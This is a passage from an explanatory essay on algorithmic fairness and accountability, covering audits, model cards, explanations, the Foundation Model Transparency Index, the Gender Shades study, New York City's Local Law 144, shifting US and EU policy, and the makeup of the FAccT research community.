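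Nissenbaum's first barrier is *many hands*. A lender may buy data from one firm, adapt a model that another firm trained, and hire a contractor to choose the final version. Bias can enter with the data and grow when the contractor chooses the final version, so each party can blame the others. Cooper and colleagues think engineers could trace such harms with enough effort.

Another barrier is the habit of treating errors as bugs, which everyone expects and nobody has to answer for. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because a statistical model always makes some mistakes. Suppose developers promise that a skin cancer detector will be 94 per cent accurate, but it does worse once hospitals start using it. They may call the drop a bug, when the cause is that they tested the detector on the wrong kinds of patients.

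If the detector does reach 94 per cent accuracy, the developers can instead use the *computer as scapegoat*. They can say that six mistakes in every hundred are within its specification, although people decided that six were acceptable. Cooper and colleagues treat Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as an example, because the company blamed the conflict between fairness measures.

The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Technology companies claim strong property rights in their software and data while disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service. Some refuse to let independent auditors examine a system because it is a trade secret. Others blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

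None of these barriers is permanent. Cooper and colleagues credit fairness researchers with insisting that modellers correct discrimination instead of dismissing it as an unavoidable bug. They recommend agreed standards of care for everyone who contributes to a system, and audits at each stage of its development.

### Audits from outside and inside

An *algorithmic audit* is a structured test of a system's behaviour or effects against a stated standard. Its findings depend largely on the information auditors can access.

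*External* auditors work without the company's help. For example, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta sent made-up users to Google, and Gender Shades compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems by sex and skin tone. External auditors are independent, but they usually see only a system's outputs, and only after it has begun to affect people. They may therefore find a disparity but not its cause, as Tschantz and Datta did.

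Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. They can inspect the training data and earlier versions of the system, interview the engineers and stop a product before launch. But they share an interest with the organisation, which can keep their findings private.

In a *cooperative* audit, outside researchers examine a system with the company's agreement, as a university team did for the hiring firm Pymetrics. They may get access to code and data that auditors working without the company's cooperation never see, and they can publish what they find. The company still decides whether to invite them and has a say in what they test, so they may answer a narrow question thoroughly and leave out the one that matters most to applicants.

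Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, give the best-known plan for an internal audit. Most of them worked at Google. They borrowed from aviation, finance and medicine, where American law already obliges the makers of medical devices to keep records of every design stage. To show how their plan works, they imagine a consultancy with two clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit has five stages:

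1. *Scoping*. The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could affect, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A bad smile detector would annoy customers, while a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.
2. *Mapping*. They record who built each part, interview the staff and begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product might fail and what would follow. The photo booth, for example, may exclude autistic people and people whose culture discourages smiling in formal pictures.
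3. *Artifact collection*. They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, and may require missing ones. The data documentation for the smile detector reveals that about 78 per cent of the people in the photographs are 45 or younger.
4. *Testing*. They try to make the system fail. They run invented profiles through the screening tool to check whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
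5. *Reflection*. They compare the results with the company's ethical principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a final report. The booth's makers might add more varied faces to the training data and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The consultancy might cancel the screening tool altogether.

Both clients are imaginary, so the examples show what auditors would do but not whether a real company would listen to them. The auditors test the product against principles the company chose, so the audit is easy to pass if those principles are undemanding. Raji and colleagues do not say how close two groups' error rates must be for a product to be acceptable. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management, and note that in aviation and medicine internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

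### Documents for the people who use a model

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, modeled on those that come with electronic components, to give auditors documents to collect at the third stage. A datasheet records how a data set was collected, whether the data concern people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting them.

A *model card* does the same for a trained model, in one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections for the card and filled them in for a smile detector, like the one in the photo booth.

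| Section | Content of the smile detector's card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built version 1 in 2018. It is a neural network that they first trained to recognise faces and then to detect smiles. |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photos, particularly for younger users. It is unsuitable for detecting emotions. |
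| Factors | The card reports results by age and gender. Race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter. |
| Metrics | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95 per cent confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Charts of the error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
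| Ethical considerations | The people in the photographs are public figures, and the researchers inferred no new information about them. |
| Caveats and recommendations | The data lack race and skin type and use only two genders. Better test data would also record the camera and the lighting. |

A firm that wants to judge job applicants' enthusiasm from video can stop reading at "intended use", because the people who labelled the photographs recorded visible smiles, not feelings. The photo booth company also needs the error rates. The detector's reports of a smile are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also misses more real smiles among men than among women, so it fails equal opportunity. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on photographs of older men.

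The card is less helpful about conditions in the booth. The test and training photographs come from the same celebrity collection, so a good result does not guarantee that the detector will work on tired customers in poor light. The ethics section is also thin, covering only the people in the photographs and not those the detector might misread.

A second card compares two versions of a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such words much more evenly. Some users had discovered the fault themselves. The developers might have found it sooner if they had published a card with version 1.

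Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the person who fills it in, and that no standard is likely to prevent misleading cards soon. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) adds that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Developers choosing between models do seem to take some notice of cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, but a download does not show that anyone read the warnings.

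### Explanations for the person affected

A refused applicant has little use for a model card and wants to know the reason for the refusal. Suppose the lender's model starts everybody at 0.65, the average score. It adds 0.01 for each $1,000 of income above $40,000, subtracts 0.02 for each $1,000 of debt above $10,000, and adds 0.02 for each year beyond five in the current job. An applicant earns $46,000, owes $14,000 and has had the same job for eight years:

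0.65 + 0.06 − 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.69

The lender's threshold is 0.80, so it refuses.

A *feature attribution* divides the score among the features. Here income contributed +0.06, debt −0.08 and time in the job +0.06, so debt was the only feature that lowered the score. These contributions depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the lender used a typical successful borrower who earns $60,000, income would contribute −0.14 and look like the main problem. In more complicated models, the effect of debt may depend on income, and two attribution methods can then produce different explanations for the same decision.

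A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With $6,000 less debt, this applicant would have scored 0.81 and got the loan. An extra $12,000 of income or six more years in the job would have had the same effect. The lender has to choose which of these changes to mention, and only some are useful advice. Unlike counterfactual fairness, this method needs no causal model of society, because the lender runs its own model again with different inputs.

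Either kind of explanation could help the applicant notice that the lender has recorded the wrong debt, but it would not reveal discrimination. Even if the lender gave every refused applicant in group B an accurate explanation, none of them would learn that it approves B half as often as A. They also would not learn who chose the threshold, which is why Cooper and colleagues hold that an interpretable model is not enough to identify who is accountable.

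### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Transparency can also mean that a company tells the public how it builds and sells its models. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured this since 2023 for *foundation models*, which are large models, including language models, that people adapt to many tasks. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tested risks; and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

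Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then sent each company its scores. The companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material that the researchers collected |
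| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, and six that the researchers compiled |

In 2023, developers disclosed far more about what their models could do than about how they had made them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives average scores of 62 per cent for capabilities, 20 per cent for data and 17 per cent each for labour and computing power. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), scores rose the next year in all three parts of the Index. Much of the rise came from a new method that let companies earn points by publishing information for the first time in their reports. Each company did this for about 17 indicators.

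The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. There are also signs of a real decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025, although it had one of the three highest scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers did not score them.

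IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta and OpenAI had led the six companies that appear in all three editions, but by 2025 they ranked last among them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to care about transparency. The 2025 scores are for models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3.

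A high score is evidence that a company discloses information, not that it behaves well. A company earns a point for describing how it pays the people who label its data, even if it pays them badly. It can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

### Does seeing lead to answering?

Much of this work assumes that people can correct a system once they can see how it works. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limitations of that assumption. Disclosure may achieve nothing if the people who receive it have no power, and may only make them more cynical. The firms that trade in personal data, for example, have so far withstood calls for openness. A company can also bury what matters under thousands of irrelevant pages. Transparency puts the work on individuals, and not everyone who needs a loan has time to study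 each lender's model. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking at how people and technology work together across a system, not only at what is inside it.

Experiments also give reason to doubt that explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The participants were not loan officers or judges, who may be more careful. Still, a lender should not assume that showing its staff a model's reasons will enable them to catch its errors.

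Disclosure has clearly worked in some cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transparency Fix* (2017) points out that prompt warnings about contamination save lives, and reports that more than 100 trials of suspected war criminals in Latin America used evidence from declassified American documents and freedom of information requests. In those trials, prosecutors could use the documents and judges could convict. *Transparent to whom* likewise argues that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience.

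This reply is compatible with most of what Ananny and Crawford say, since both sides hold that the value of disclosure depends on who receives it. Bovens's forum is an audience with the power to impose consequences. The Index's readers lack that power, which helps explain why a company can score 14 or decline to take part. A regulator with the lender's approval counts for each group could demand a justification, but an applicant with the same table could do little alone. The applicant needs the reasons for the decision in their own case and a way to correct mistakes in the data.

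Cooper and colleagues also suggest *strict liability*, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victims, even if nobody proves fault. People could then win compensation without finding out which of the many people involved made the mistake, but they would still have to show that they were harmed. Showing discrimination usually takes figures for a whole group of applicants, which often only the lender has.

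## Has the research changed companies and laws?

Fairness research has changed some products, and the best evidence comes from face analysis. In 2018 two researchers showed that software from three companies often failed on darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months, and a second test found far fewer errors. The evidence about laws is weaker. Governments have cited the research and employed some of the researchers, but it is much harder to know how different their laws would be without them. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but few employers have published one.

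### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The photographs developers normally used for such tests were badly suited to finding racial differences in accuracy. In IJB-A, a collection that a US government agency had designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. A program could misclassify all of those women and still be right about more than 95 per cent of the people.

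Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the people in the collection. A dermatologist gave each person a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different.

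In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold to software developers. Megvii's product is called Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
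| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company that looked only at the last column could have thought its product was ready to sell. Comparing only men with women, or only darker with lighter skin, would have revealed a problem but understated it. Face++ was wrong about 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people, but that figure averages a very low error rate for the men among them and a very high one for the women.

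Poor photography is unlikely to explain the errors. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were sharp and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there about men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. The test can't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

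### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The companies received the results in December 2017, and the researchers named them publicly in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 |
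|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

None of the three named companies had to make its software worse for lighter-skinned men to achieve this, and their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Fairness and accuracy did not conflict in this case, because the software had been bad at recognising some people.

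Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group, although FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described them as "a kind of control group". Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them deliberately. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the first audit had probably influenced it already, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. The comparison does show that in August 2018 a large company was still selling software that failed on almost a third of darker-skinned women, so the industry as a whole had not solved the problem.

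The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced the new versions of their software. Given this and the timing, it is reasonable to conclude that the audit prompted, or at least hastened, those two updates. How much the software would have improved anyway is unknown.

The companies' software might also have improved more on these portraits than on other faces. Nobody had given the companies the collection, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found. Most of the difference seems to arise because IBM counted only the answers about which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, while the auditors counted every answer.

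Face software that got better at guessing people's sex could still be unfair in other ways. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that tests such software, examined 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM tried to get better data by assembling a million photographs from the website Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to help train face recognition.

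In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. These decisions were much bigger than a software update, but they are harder to credit to the audits because they came during nationwide protests over racism and policing, after civil rights groups had campaigned against the technology for years.

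### New York City's compulsory audits

Microsoft and IBM had reputations to protect and could fix their software fairly cheaply. Many employers have less reason to respond to criticism, and outsiders usually can't test their software. New York City responded by requiring audits by law. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules forbid employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and which characteristics the software assesses. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

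The auditor has to compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations such as black women and white men. For software that selects people, the measure is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

This is the calculation behind the four-fifths rule. In the city's worked example, white men are the most successful applicants, and the employer selects 215 out of 412, or 52.2 per cent. It selects 95 of 226 black men, or 42.0 per cent, so their impact ratio is 0.806. The ratio for Native American women is 0.789, which is below four-fifths, but the employer selects seven of only 17 applicants, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios based on so few people are unstable, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which means the smallest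 groups get the least protection from the audit.

When software scores every applicant instead of selecting some, the auditor finds the median score, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest group's share. This required calculation can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

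The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, although the figure might help somebody sue under other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave open how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it. Employers may exclude some of their past data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose this.

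### Why so few audits appeared

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers for the published audits, as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops or warehouses.

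About 95 per cent of these employers published no audit, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of them broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and reverses the weights does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, using its software in a way the law doesn't cover, or not using such software at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

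The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with bad results have a strong reason to keep them private, since a published ratio could be used against them in a discrimination case, while the city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general, and they can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

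Enforcement was weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants who never received a notice would have little reason to suspect that software was involved. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

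The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department overall. It is not yet clear whether this will extend to hiring software.

Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a test of the community's hope that audits would make companies answer for their systems, and the early results are disappointing. They are weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general than against this law, because the city left out measures that might have made the audits work. It did not require every employer to declare whether it uses such software, collect the audits in a public register, or set a ratio below which an employer must explain itself. Without a declaration, even an energetic regulator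 must first find out which employers use which software.

### Influence on policy

Public records show how Gender Shades reached policymakers. Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in written testimony to Congress. Kamala Harris, then a senator, referred to Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies about police use of face recognition. The European Commission cited it as an example of bias in face analysis in its 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, a precursor to the EU AI Act. These citations show that officials used the research to argue for regulation, but not that it determined what any law says.

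Researchers have also brought the community's ideas directly into government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the proxy problem with Sorelle Friedler and later helped run the first CRAFT sessions, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021. There he helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. One of its five principles is protection from algorithmic discrimination, under which developers should use representative data, guard against proxies, and test for disparities before and after a system goes into use. Another principle is notice and explanation. But the Blueprint was guidance that companies did not have to follow.

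The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding, and several of its provisions resemble ideas from the research. Its high-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. For these systems, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Developers may process sensitive information, such as a person's ethnic origin, when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias. This exception fits the finding that deleting group membership from data does not remove discrimination. Article 11 and an annex require developers to document where the data came from, how people labelled them, and how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on.

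Datasheets and model cards contain much of the same information as the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence that the research influenced the Act, because EU law required makers of machinery and medical devices to keep technical documentation long before anyone proposed a model card, and the Act follows the same approach to product safety. The Act also lets developers choose which measure of fairness to use.

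New York City's Local Law 144 requires algorithmic audits, which fairness researchers had argued for. But the formula in the city's rules comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978. Fairness researchers and the city both borrowed the calculation from employment law.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, that older law is now in doubt. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end liability for disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give such cases low priority and review pending investigations, lawsuits and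 settlements that rely on the theory. The attorney general must repeal or amend the relevant regulations on racial discrimination under Title VI, which covers organisations receiving federal money.

The administration argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, and that such balancing is itself discrimination. People who hold the anticlassification view of discrimination law will find this persuasive. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies that the executive order rests on a misunderstanding of the law, and objects that it encourages agencies to ask judges to lift court orders the agencies have already won.

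An executive order cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue. But the applicant will find it harder to get the employer's figures than a federal agency would, because the agency has the power to demand them.

Agencies have since gone further. The FTC has given up disparate-impact cases altogether on the ground that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes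 two ways in which the office would make a case harder to win:

- The applicant would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that outside factors or other practices did not.
- The employer would need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless somebody proved otherwise.

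Barocas and Selbst warned in 2016 that an employer with an accurate model already has a good defence. On the office's reading, even an employer with a mediocre model might have one. Courts do not have to adopt that reading, but federal agencies are likely to follow it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination. If these include the Uniform Guidelines, the four-fifths rule would lose its federal source. New York's formula would still apply, because the city wrote it into its own rules.

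The change in policy threatens the research as well as its uses. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American computer science, began canceling grants that did not match its new priorities, and gave work on diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Much research on algorithmic bias is close enough to that description to be at risk, so some projects will probably lose funding, but the policy alone doesn't show how many.

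### States and the EU

The United States has no comprehensive national law on AI, as the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) observes, and states and cities have been making their own rules. Since October 2025 California's regulations on employment discrimination have expressly covered automated systems, and employers must keep the related records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' obligations there as increasingly complex. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The ban on postcodes addresses the same problem as the example of the lender, although lawyers and regulators were worrying about neighbourhoods and race in lending long before FAT/ML.

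Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over changes. Under the order of April 2025, the US attorney general was to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors. A further order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's in particular.

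The EU has kept the AI Act's rules on bias but may apply them later than planned. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, with the technical standards that companies need unfinished, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It is therefore too early to judge whether the Act's provisions on data and documentation have made any system less discriminatory.

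## Who makes up the community, and whose values does it pursue?

Officials in New York, Washington and Brussels have drawn on this research, so it matters whose concerns it reflects, especially on procedural accounts of the common good, which judge a policy partly by who had a say in it. Members of FAccT have studied their own community several times and found that fairness dominates the papers, usually in the sense of equal outcomes for groups, and that most studies of people use only American participants. In the one survey that asked about politics, nobody who answered was a conservative. Members disagree about taking money from technology companies, and many have argued with AI safety researchers about whether present or future harms deserve more attention.

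### What the papers study

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers and extended abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. A paper could count under several topics.

| Topic | Share of papers | Most common subject within it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | Discrimination between groups |
| Accountability | 26% | Professional codes and standards |
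| Transparency | 26% | Explaining a model's decisions |
| Long-term impact | 17% | Trust and disinformation |
| Other, such as privacy | 31% | |

Most of the papers on fairness compared outcomes between groups, as equal opportunity and the four-fifths rule do. Few addressed whether a procedure was fair, for example whether a lender lets refused applicants make their case. The papers on accountability mostly proposed audit tools or industry standards, which companies can apply to themselves. They contained little about regulation or how to enforce it.

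The share of legal work seems to have changed little since then. Laufer and colleagues classified 9.9 per cent of the papers as law, and about 9 per cent of the papers ACM FAccT accepted in 2026 were mainly about law and policy. The comparison probably understates the growth, because each 2026 paper could have only one main focus.

The researchers also relied heavily on a few old data sets. Of 75 papers that used ready-made data, 14 used American census data on incomes, 13 used the COMPAS data from Broward County and eight used German credit records. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original data about the world. Public data sets are free and make results easy to compare, but using them leads researchers to study problems that somebody else has already recorded.

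### What members say they value

For the same study, Laufer and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Sixty replied, or 6.5 per cent. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67 per cent chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The others wrote their own answers, most often "socialist".

If these 54 people were a random sample, conservatives and libertarians would very probably make up less than 6 per cent of the community. But they chose to reply, and conservatives who felt out of place might have been less likely to do so. The mailing list also left out people who only attended the conference and people whose papers were rejected. The survey is reasonable evidence that the community leans left, but not of how far it leans. The five researchers who designed it all describe themselves as liberal, progressive or left-wing, and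 say they began it because they thought FAccT needed a wider range of political views.

A lack of conservatives could affect the research. In the United States, conservatives are more likely to hold the anticlassification view of discrimination law, which rules out separate thresholds for each race. If few reviewers hold that view, authors will rarely have to answer its best arguments.

Laufer and colleagues also asked which values the conference should add to the three in its name. Thirty-six people answered, and their suggestions included dignity, freedom, privacy, solidarity, loyalty, safety and sustainability. Some wanted more attention to capitalism and power, or to indigenous and other non-Western values. Others wanted ways to balance individual interests against collective ones.

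To see which values the papers already expressed, Laufer and colleagues counted words from a psychologists' dictionary that sorts terms under five moral foundations. Fairness and its opposites accounted for 53.5 per cent of the matches, as might be expected at a conference with fairness in its name. Loyalty accounted for 19 per cent, but mostly because the dictionary lists "group" and "community" under loyalty, and papers on error rates often have to mention groups. They noticed this and concluded that care and fairness are the foundations that matter in the papers. Jacobs and Wallach's warning about validity also applies to these counts.

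In their open answers, respondents also disagreed about what the community is for. Some complained that FAccT improves technologies in small steps without asking whether anyone should use them. Others thought it had become a place for complaint, and one reported hearing colleagues speak of engineers with "true disdain". On average, members rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixing disciplines on the quality of peer review.

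### Whose lives appear in the research

Psychologists use the word WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are a minority of the world's population but supply most of the participants in psychology experiments. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) checked whether FAccT research also relies mostly on WEIRD participants. Of the 416 papers they collected from 2018 to 2022, 128 studied people whose country they could identify. In 84 per cent of these, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63 per cent, all came from the United States.

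Most of the papers with participants from elsewhere were ones whose researchers had interviewed or surveyed local people. Reusing existing data tends to preserve the bias, because two of the three most popular data sets are American. The bias limits what the research can show, since a test for differences between black and white Americans may suit a lender in Georgia but would miss caste discrimination in India.

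People can also be missing from papers about their own country. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read four years of papers from FAccT and AIES. They recorded whether each paper dealt with a concrete use or people's experience, and whether it named the groups at risk. They found that many papers had commendable aims but discussed harm in the abstract. They conclude that all work on AI ethics should attend to "structural factors and actual existing harms" (quoted in Young, Katell and Krafft, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, 2022). That seems too demanding for every paper. For example, the proofs about conflicting fairness measures don't mention any victims, but they explain what happened to defendants in Broward County. The criticism is much stronger when applied to the papers as a whole, because a community that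 seldom hears from benefit claimants or defendants can easily misjudge which problems matter to them.

One response has been to ask researchers for a *positionality statement*, which describes parts of their identity or background that may have influenced their work. FAccT's programme chairs recommended such statements in 2024, and many more authors then wrote them. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, examined every statement at the conference from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but many authors listed their identities without discussing how these had affected the work. Few reflected on how working for a company might have affected them, and some wrote as though their identity had dictated their choice of methods.

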